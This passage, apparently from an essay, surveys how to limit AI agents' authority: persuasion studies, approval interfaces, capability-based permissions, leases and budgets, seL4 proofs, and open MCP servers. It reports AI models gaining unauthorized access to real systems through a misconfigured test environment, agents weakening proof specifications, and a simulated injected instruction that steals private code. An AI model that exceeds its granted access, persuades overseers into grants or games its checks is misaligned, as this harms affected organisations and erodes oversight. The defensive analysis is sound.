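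The evidence up to mid-2025 did not show that either language models or humans were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including an earlier version of the quiz experiment, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between models and humans was practically zero (g = 0.02 standard deviations). Results varied widely between studies, and many of the models were already old in mid-2025.

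*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models could move political opinions, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. The most effective type of instruction moved ratings by an average of 10.6 points compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up of one model's conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

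Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Giving a model personal information about the participant raised its persuasiveness by less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about an agent that knows its manager well, although the information came from a questionnaire, which reveals much less about a person than a year of working together.

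By 2026, models were outperforming skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and AI by about 21 pence.

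### From changed opinions to granted access

None of these experiments asked anyone to grant access to a computer system, and a ten-point shift in opinion does not mean that one manager in ten would hand over a password. Participants had no professional duty to refuse. They couldn't ask a colleague or wait until the next day, and the quiz takers were forbidden to search the web. A manager can ask, wait and search, and may be fired for a bad decision.

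Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. In the second, a conversation with AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across models and instructions, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). A model that is better at changing opinions may therefore be no better at getting a request approved. Signing a petition is also much less risky than granting administrator rights.

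The manager is in a worse position than the participants in two other ways. The effects on signing were mostly among people who already supported the cause, and a manager who wants the website to work already supports much of what the agent is trying to do. A capability with no expiry date also lasts until someone revokes it, even if the persuasion that obtained it fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the average effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

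On balance, the evidence on inattention is stronger than the evidence on persuasion. People have approved harmful requests after hearing almost no argument for them, but no one has yet measured how much a persuasive agent would increase such approvals.

### Narrower channels and fewer prompts

The company could limit what the agent can write to the manager. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of this by holding AI to the debaters' message length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds. The AI then lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so short, slow messages can be persuasive too.

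A stricter approach would have the agent ask the manager for server access on a form. The agent would choose a server, a length of time and one of a few standard reasons, and could not argue its case. It also could not explain a problem nobody had foreseen, so the manager would have to investigate personally. The agent could still try to persuade the manager through the web pages and code comments it writes as part of its job.

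Anthropic made a similar choice for auto mode. The model that reviews actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. Giving the reviewer this material made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without it, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a value or invented it.

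In an early test, this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but classified it as something the user had consented to. Automatic review avoids the fatigue of human review, but it still depends on interpreting what the user meant. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history.

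Auto mode also stops the agent and asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This limits how often the agent can try again, but it interrupts some legitimate work.

Companies can also ask people to review fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, so each question about a harmless action leaves less attention for a dangerous one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Fewer prompts would help, but someone then has to decide in advance which actions need review, and if they wrongly exempt an action, no person sees the request.

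### Summaries from trusted records

A manager who reads only the agent's account of a request depends on the agent's honesty. Separate software can instead record what the agent did and build the request from that record. Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same requests, with 20 volunteers for each.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
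|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the screen quoted the user's restriction and showed, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

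These summaries roughly doubled the time per decision, and reviewers found the work more demanding. Reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests. Even with the best version, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests, and that version was no better than the full log when the violation depended on a chain of steps.

The recording software can also fail. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and it did worse when part of the record was missing. A reviewer who trusts a confident but incomplete summary may be worse off than one who knows that facts are missing. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people catch deliberately wrong summaries, but they recommend doing so.

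### Approval by two people

If two people must approve a request and each independently approves a bad one with probability p, a bad request passes with probability p². At the 55.0% rate for ordinary prompts, about 30% of bad requests would pass. At the 86.4% rate among Anthropic's testers, about 75% would. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good requests. If each person approves 91.7% of them, only about 84% get both approvals.

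Two managers' errors are probably not independent. Managers who read the same misleading message are likely to make the same mistake, and each may read less carefully because they expect the other to check. None of the approval studies above tested pairs of reviewers, so the benefit of adding a second manager is unknown. It would probably be larger if the second manager got the facts from a separate source and could not exchange messages with the agent.

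*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit from the output they approve. The website manager does benefit, because approving a request is often the quickest way to get the website fixed. However, a small company may not have a second administrator, and if it does, urgent repairs would have to wait for both people.

### Grants that no single person can make

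The company can also reduce G itself. In Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can request more within an "envelope" that its owner sets beforehand. The extra authority expires automatically. The organisation's security staff also set a ceiling that forbids certain combinations, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Approval during a task cannot override either limit, so persuading the manager would gain the agent no authority beyond them.

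Each grant also uses up part of a budget, and the deduction grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The deduction is multiplied by s = 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has or would have after the grant. One of the three properties gives s = 1.5, two give s = 3, and all three would make the deduction infinite, so the system refuses. Repeated requests also increase the deduction, which discourages an agent from asking repeatedly.

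Parkinson and colleagues have proposed this system but not tested it. Its main drawback is that legitimate work outside the envelope has to wait for a policy change. An agent could also still gain authority, though more slowly, because persistent demand for extra authority can prompt the owner to consider enlarging the baseline. An agent that kept finding plausible reasons to need the second server might eventually get permanent access to it.

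If the manager lost the right to issue capabilities, they could still use administrator rights to do what the agent asks, so the company would do better to have the agent report to an employee without administrator rights. That employee could pass a request on to an administrator, but the administrator would hear it from a colleague who can answer questions about it, and the agent could not argue with the administrator directly. Someone in the company must still be able to change the policy, but the company can choose who that is, whether the agent can contact them and how long a change takes.

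## Authority gained through trade and growing trust

People can also have good reasons to give an agent more access. If the website agent does useful work, it may earn money, and the staff may come to rely on it and check it less. This can happen without deception or carelessness, even if the agent obeys every rule.

### Money as a capability

A capability system can represent money as well as files and servers. *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) shows how to build financial contracts out of capabilities in E, a programming system. Its example is a covered call option, which gives the buyer the right to purchase at a fixed price an asset that the seller already owns. The contract coordinated five parties who did not trust one another, and programming it required no new cryptography.

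Sending someone a capability usually doesn't take it away from the sender. If the website agent sends a helper its reference to the repository, both can then use the repository. Money has to work differently, because someone who pays $10 must no longer have the $10. The classic design, which Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint* implements, uses a mint and purses. A purse's holder can read its balance, create an empty purse in the same currency, and move money between purses, so that one balance falls by as much as the other rises. Only the mint can create a purse with new money in it. To pay for something, a buyer can move the price into an empty purse and send that purse to the seller, who then moves the money into a purse the buyer can't reach.

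Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* describes a system of digital coins. A seller who receives a coin sends it to the mint, which cancels it and issues a new one, so any copy the buyer kept is worthless. Everyone gets the capability to exchange coins, but the capability to issue them stays secret.

Trade also requires that neither side can take the goods and keep the money. *Capabilities, Trust, and Risk* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) presents a contract for this, which Mark Miller, Tom Van Cutsem and Bill Tulloh wrote in 42 lines of JavaScript. Alice's money and Bob's shares first go into temporary purses. If both arrive, the program gives Alice the shares and Bob the money. If either party cancels or a transfer fails, the program returns what it holds.

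### Buying access

These designs stop an agent from creating money or spending it twice, but they don't limit how much it can earn. Suppose the company gives the website agent a purse with $200 and lets it sell small services and keep the income. If it reinvests everything and earns 10% a month, it will have about $628 after a year and about $6,180 after three, without breaking any of the currency's rules.

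The agent can then spend the money on capabilities. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, a sale is an introduction, so the agent can buy only from parties it can reach. Before the agent had money, it relied on a reachable party's goodwill or poor judgement to get a capability, but payment gives that party a commercial reason to hand it over. If the agent can pay strangers on the internet, its authority includes the use of anything they sell that it can afford.

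The website agent's original grant avoids most of this. It gives the agent a monthly hosting allowance but no purse, and the agent can't save anything as long as the payment program doesn't carry unspent money over to the next month. The company can send any income from the website to an account that the agent can't use. An advantage of capability discipline is that a company can let an agent buy things without letting it own anything.

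It is much harder to stop the agent from gaining knowledge, a good reputation or the dependence of the people it works for. None of these is a reference, so rules about references don't limit them. Suppose that after two years only the agent understands how the website works. The manager can still revoke all four of its capabilities in a minute, but the company would then have three weeks of trouble with the website while it replaced the agent. The manager will therefore probably put up with behaviour that would have ended the arrangement in the first month, even though neither the agent's permissions nor the manager's have changed.

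### AI agents that run shops

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, tested whether an AI agent could run a business. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop lost money, and employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

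In the second phase the agent had newer models and better tools, including software for keeping customer records. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that within a year the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes.

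Anthropic opened the shops in other cities because employees there felt left out, so the agent's reach grew without its having to ask. This happened even though, as The Decoder notes, people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems. The customers were mostly staff of an AI company who were curious about the experiment, so the trial is weak evidence of how an agent would do against ordinary competitors. Trade can also reduce an agent's resources, as it did in the first phase when the agent sold tungsten at a loss.

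### Permissions that outlast their purpose

People often grant access for a particular job and then leave it in place. Developers who store code on GitHub can set up workflows, which are scripts that run automatically when, for instance, someone changes the code. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows and classified 99.8% as over-privileged because they could change the code repository as well as read it.

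The main cause was GitHub's default, which gave every workflow write access unless the developer specified something narrower. Only about 900 workflows specified any permissions. The 99.8% probably overstates how many had access they didn't need, because the sample covered repositories whose workflows update the repository or call GitHub's programming interfaces, and some of those workflows need write access. But the unneeded access was dangerous. One add-on, which turned bug reports into blog posts, had a flaw that let anyone run commands by filing a specially written report. Because of the default, those commands could also change the project's code.

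GitHub (2023) later made read-only access the default, but only for new accounts and repositories. Existing ones kept their settings, and a new repository inside an existing organisation inherited that organisation's setting, so repositories created after the change could still get the old default. Four months later, GitHub released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends the minimum permissions, and said that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows in its sample still specified no permissions.

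Excess permissions last because they cause no trouble for the people who could remove them, at least until an attacker finds one. When a workflow lacks a permission it needs, by contrast, it stops and someone complains. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

Another reason is that a general-purpose agent's next task may need more access than its current one. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the user would have to issue another if they then asked the assistant to fix some code.

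### Less review with experience

Users also become more likely to let an agent run without any manual approval as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a turn can contain from one action to more than a hundred, so a higher rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision of each action. The difference may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who distrust it are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

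People were also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any reviews that its customers carried out later.

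Some of this trust becomes standing permission to act. Most of the rules that Claude Code users had written to skip permission prompts were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they stay in the user's settings and apply again if the user switches to another mode.

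Growing trust is often reasonable. If an agent has completed 750 sessions without doing harm, and the sessions are independent and alike, a user can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/750, or 0.4% per session. This is good evidence about the next session of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent would do with administrator rights, which it has never had, and almost no evidence if the agent behaved well in order to get them.

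### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the same process could cost humanity its influence over society, even if no AI ever seizes power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even though each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it. Losing influence in one area can then make it harder to correct losses in others. For example, companies that earn most of their money through AI could use it to influence the laws that govern AI.

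Capability discipline doesn't address this directly. Even if every agent in such an economy had only a few narrow permissions, people could still end up making few of the important decisions. That possibility also makes Miller's hope for a society of many limited agents less reassuring, since agents that limit one another's power may still stop serving people.

One reply is that nobody has to hand over decisions just because an AI could make them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which cites the disempowerment argument, treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision rather than an inevitable result of its growing ability. A company could have staff choose what goes on the website even if the agent would choose faster. This is a good answer to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it deals less well with competition. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions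 they make more slowly than an agent may lose business to one that doesn't, so the choice would probably have to be made across an industry or by law.

Another possible reply is that people could keep owning the agents and collecting their earnings. The purse design would help, because an agent's income can go straight to its owner. But ownership is worth something only as long as courts and governments enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these institutions, among others, to become less responsive.

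Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, leaving the rest to Claude. People who knew the subject well delegated more work at a time, with each instruction setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. If people keep control of the goals, this looks more like ordinary management than disempowerment, but seven months of data from one coding tool can't show whether they will.

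### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues designed elastic least privilege, the system of baselines, envelopes and ceilings, partly to stop access granted for a temporary need from becoming permanent. Their example is a coding agent whose user works on 50 repositories.

| Part | What it does | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sets what the agent always holds, at no cost | Reading public bug reports in two repositories |
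| Envelope | Sets the most it can get without a policy change | Reading and changing all 50 repositories, and proposing changes |
| Ceiling | Rules out some authority completely | Deletion, administrative changes and the Rule of Two combination |
| Lease | Sets how long it can hold anything extra | Up to 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | Pays for the extra authority | Up to 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

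Each extra permission has a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing or 9 for administering, and e is the total weight of everything the agent holds above its baseline. The agent pays e units a minute for as long as it holds the permissions, whether or not it uses them, plus the surcharges for repeated requests and for nearing a forbidden combination. It can see the prices and return a permission early to save money. If its budget reaches zero, the system that issues the permissions takes back everything above the baseline.

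This leads to a limit on how much extra authority the agent can hold over time. During T minutes it can spend only what was in the budget at the start (b), plus the refill (at most r a minute), plus any top-ups its owner approves (Δ). Since it pays at least e a minute,

∫ e dt ≤ b + rT + Δ

A day has 1,440 minutes. If the budget starts full and the owner approves no top-ups, the limit for a day is

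600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 weighted unit-minutes

This is an average weight of about 5.4, roughly the same as holding five read permissions, or not quite two write permissions, all day. The limit holds whatever the model does, as long as the agent can act only through the issuer. The limit is lower in the example because the agent always reads bug reports that strangers could have written. This is one of the three properties in the Rule of Two, so the agent uses up its allowance at least 1.5 times as fast as the basic rate. That reduces the limit to 5,200 unit-minutes, an average weight of about 3.6.

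The agent can hold much more than the average for a short time. The issuer grants a request if the budget would last at least ten minutes with everything the agent would then hold, so an agent with a full budget can use up to 60 units a minute.

Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack in which an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It can't afford the ninth repository, and the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent that is supposed to be summarising bug reports. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to the eight repositories it had obtained, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes.

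The ceiling, not the budget, prevented the theft by blocking the agent from publishing anything after it had read private code. The block remained after the agent lost access to the repositories, because the issuer keeps a record of what kinds of material the agent has read until someone discards the agent's working memory. The system therefore accounts only crudely for what the agent knows, and it can't track information that the agent has passed to someone else.

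### Lasting effects of temporary authority

The limit applies to the authority an agent holds, not to the results of using it. An agent can copy a customer list in seconds, or use a one-minute permission to pay for a year of hosting. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that they limit "exposure rather than harm", and recommend that any irreversible action either require separate approval each time or be ruled out by the ceiling. Money, knowledge and reputation don't add to e, so an agent could return to its baseline every night and still become richer and better informed each day.

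The limit also doesn't count permissions in the baseline. Suppose persistent demand leads the owner to add write access for one repository to the baseline. The agent then has an additional 3 × 1,440 = 4,320 unit-minutes of authority a day, but the limit on its extra authority is still 7,800. The system also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses, which GitHub's old default never did. But Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate.

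The design is untested, and the numbers in the example are illustrative. The biggest open question is whether agents would respond to the prices. Earlier schemes of this kind, which go back to a 2004 proposal for American intelligence staff, were designed for people. One relied on employees saving their budgets because heavy spending made an audit more likely. An agent wouldn't fear an audit, so it might ignore the prices until its budget ran out, or save so much that it failed to finish its work, though the limit would hold in either case.

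Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a stricter arrangement in which an agent's authority can only shrink during a task. If the agent needs more, someone has to authorise a new task. The system also uses past activity to suggest wider or narrower grants, but approved changes apply only to future tasks. Repeated requests alone are weak evidence for a wider grant, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. Lack of use isn't conclusive evidence for a narrower one either, because the company may need a permission that nobody has used for a year to recover from a rare failure.

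## What the bound assumes about the machines that enforce it

The daily limit on an agent's extra authority holds only if the agent can't act except through the software that issues its permissions, and that software works. Every other guarantee about capabilities has the same two conditions. These guarantees depend on what security engineers call the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software and settings whose failure could break the guarantee. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

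For the website agent, the trusted computing base includes the payment program that enforces the $200 limit, the software that checks the agent's calls, the operating system that stops the agent's program from altering either of them, and the processor they all run on. It also includes the settings that connect these parts, so the guarantee depends on whoever can change those settings. The language model is outside the trusted computing base because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's intentions.

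### What the seL4 proofs establish

The most critical software in the base is the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the machine. A flaw there can undo every restriction above it. A microkernel reduces this risk by giving as little code as possible that control, but Heiser notes in *seL4* that some risk remains, since commercial systems built on microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities.

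seL4 is a microkernel that uses capabilities, and its developers have proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. Developers finished this proof in 2009, and the seL4 project reports that nobody has since found a functional error in the verified code, about 10,000 lines. Over the same period, people did find small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs leave out, such as the code that starts the machine.

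A kernel could follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification let programs take authority they shouldn't have. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues therefore proved two further properties. The proofs start from a policy, a graph much like the take-grant graph. Engineers sort the programs, memory and other objects into groups, and draw arrows to show what each group may do to another. A running system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, and the graph must allow the authority that each one gives.

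- Integrity means that when a program runs, it can change only what the policy allows its group to change.
- Authority confinement means that however capabilities move between programs, the group never gains authority beyond the policy.

Both properties hold whatever the program's code does, so engineers can apply them to software they could never check line by line. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. A Linux system with millions of lines of untrusted code handles the traffic, and the theorems limit what it can change. But a small program has to start the Linux system and connect it to the right network. This program has enough authority to break the policy, so the theorems don't cover it and engineers have to verify it separately.

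The theorems also don't apply to a group that completely controls another, and the policy has to treat two groups as completely controlling each other if either can send capabilities to the other. The website agent's manager can issue capabilities to the agent, so the company would have to put both in the same group, and the theorems would then set no limit between them. The result is the same as in the take-grant graph, where the agent and the manager were on one island. Sewell and colleagues think they could relax this restriction, but only by making the proof more complex.

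### What the proofs assume

Later proofs added availability (one program can't interfere with another's access to resources) and confidentiality (a program can't learn another's information without permission). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which these results hold.

| Assumption | What engineers must check by other means |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as its formal model predicts | Faults, tampering and operation outside normal conditions |
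| The hand-written assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm processors |
| The kernel starts in the right state | About 1,200 lines of boot code |
| Devices that access memory directly behave properly | The drivers that control those devices |
| The hardware model includes every way information can travel (confidentiality only) | Timing, a common covert channel |

Integrity also requires that engineers don't give isolated programs write access to one another, because even a correct kernel will enforce a careless configuration. For some configurations, the project offers a verified tool that sets up the system from a written description of the intended access rights. Not every proof covers every type of processor, and engineers have found defects in unverified versions, including one for machines with several processor cores.

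Researchers are working on several of these gaps. The abstracts for the 2026 seL4 summit describe extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors and verifying an existing network driver (seL4, 2026). Work to prove that the kernel prevents timing leaks has produced results but is not finished.

None of these proofs covers the programs that run on top of the kernel. If the website company's payment program used the wrong limit, $2,000, to check the agent's spending, seL4 would still protect that program from interference while it approved the payments. The company would also have to verify or test the payment program.

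### Servers that accept any caller

The services that agents use in practice are far from this standard. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the survey that Wei and Xiong cite, used search engines that index machines on the internet to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. The researchers sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. A manual check of 100 found one mistake.

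Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 relied on a fixed token or key. The remaining 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that gives a program a token for a user's account after the user logs in and approves access. In a separate sample, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, although some used other authentication.

Many of the open servers may be harmless, since most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which someone had put online without authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records.

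Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Almost all of the servers (96.6%) had flaws in how they registered new client programs. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let someone take over an account. The 119 were not a random sample, because the researchers could test only servers that let new programs register automatically and had to exclude 316 behind strict company access controls. The sample therefore probably leaves out the best-protected servers, and the result doesn't show that every OAuth server has a flaw.

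The protocol's history may explain some of this. Its first version, in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the required framework for connections over the web, and two more revisions that year changed the rules again.

These findings matter because a company can't limit an agent by withholding a capability for a server that doesn't require one. If the website agent's program can open any network connection, its authority includes whatever the open servers allow anyone to do. The company can prevent this by restricting the agent's connections to the addresses its work requires. Flawed OAuth servers are a different problem, because they may let an outsider use access that the company granted correctly.

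### Test environments with an open connection

A company can also be wrong about what its own agent can reach. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity exercise. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth. The instructions in all four exercises stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) locates the misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, so the trusted computing base included another company's settings.

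The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August because it missed the relevant records in its first search. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A checkpoint can log refused calls only if it exists, so a company can believe for months that a missing boundary is in place unless someone tests it.

Anthropic also changed its view of the models' conduct. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It concluded that they had shown "biased reasoning", by disregarding or misreading evidence that the systems were real, and "recklessness", by being willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination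 between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercises. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That supports the narrow claim for capability discipline, since working isolation would have stopped the models despite their poor judgement. But this protection depends heavily on the isolation working. Once it had failed, the only remaining limits were the models' abilities and conduct and the defences of the organisations they reached. Anthropic describes secure infrastructure as one of several layers of defence that it needs.

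Capability discipline makes forgotten configuration steps less dangerous. If a program starts with no network access and an engineer forgets to grant it, the task fails and someone notices, as happens when a GitHub workflow lacks a permission. If the engineer has to block access instead, a forgotten step can leave the connection open without anyone noticing. An engineer can still grant the wrong capability, and that error can also go unnoticed.

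### AI that finds flaws and AI that writes proofs

AI is making it riskier to rely on unverified enforcement. In an abstract for the seL4 summit, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, writes that AI code analysis produced "annoying AI-slop" in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. He thinks the change threatens the survival of smaller programming communities, though this is one person's account.

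Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers do. But a fix protects only the machines that have it installed, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. Defenders have the best chance when the trusted computing base is small and rarely changes, because they could plausibly fix every flaw the tools can find. In a large system that changes every week, new code keeps introducing flaws. An agent may also be able to find flaws in the software meant to contain it.

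A proof avoids this race for the properties it covers, because if its assumptions hold, there is no violation for an attacker to find. The obstacle has been the labor required. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They trained a small language model on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had held back, of which it proved 51.67%. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, for GPT-4 on a different set of theorems. They gave their model the relevant definitions and earlier results, so the test measured how well it could continue an existing project.

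A more ambitious project started with no existing proof of its kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rent for several cloud machines. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, while the two researchers designed the overall approach and typed 6,058 instructions, half of them no longer than 13 words.

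The theorems establish that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent after a power failure. They cover boot code, assembly code and devices that access memory directly, whereas seL4's proofs rely on assumptions about all three. They also cover a sandbox in which an unverified program can modify files only through handles it inherited when it started. This is the same arrangement as giving `cat` two open files, with a proof that the program can't get around the restriction.

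The proof also took little work to maintain. Any change to the kernel's code can move the addresses that the proofs refer to. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times, and the median update took an agent 35 minutes. A company that frequently has to fix its software could not use verification if every fix required months of new proof work.

The researchers didn't have to trust the agents' proofs, because a proof assistant checked them. But a proof assistant doesn't check whether a theorem is useful. At one stage, the theorem about power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't establish whether files survived. The agents had noted this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers discovered it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. The agents also sometimes weakened a specification to make a proof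 easier, until the researchers moved specifications into separate files.

Someone therefore still has to read what the theorem states. For the main result about xv6, this means reading about 4,600 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. That is much less than 1.6 million, but the definitions can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official processor model, and 77 tests comparing their model of the whole machine with other implementations revealed 35 differences. For example, their model assumed that a disk carries out requests in order, but in one implementation it did not. They corrected the model and then had to revise the proofs.

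The xv6 result also doesn't establish some properties a company would want for an AI agent, such as that the system keeps making progress or that one program can't leak information to another, which seL4's confidentiality proof does establish within its limits. Scale is another limitation. The project needed about 240 lines of proof for each line of the kernel, and at that ratio a ten-million-line kernel would need 2.4 billion. For now, it makes more sense to keep the trusted computing base small and verify that than to verify a large conventional system.

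Cheaper proofs will probably help most with kernels, payment programs and call-checking software, which engineers can specify precisely. They would not have protected the customer database that someone put online without authentication, or the test environments with an open connection, unless somebody had also specified and checked who should be able to reach what. Companies may soon have more reason to do this work. At the seL4 summit, June Andronick of the verification company Proofcraft was due to report that a draft European security standard for operating systems now accepts formal verification as a way to reduce some risks. The standard was still being finalised, and the law it supports applies in full from December 2027.

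## Power-seeking theorems and what removing options changes

Flawed servers and persuadable managers matter more if agents look for them. An agent might do so because an attacker injected an instruction or because its task seemed to require more access. It might also do so because more power would help it achieve almost any goal, a more general reason that researchers have debated for nearly twenty years.

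### The instrumental convergence thesis

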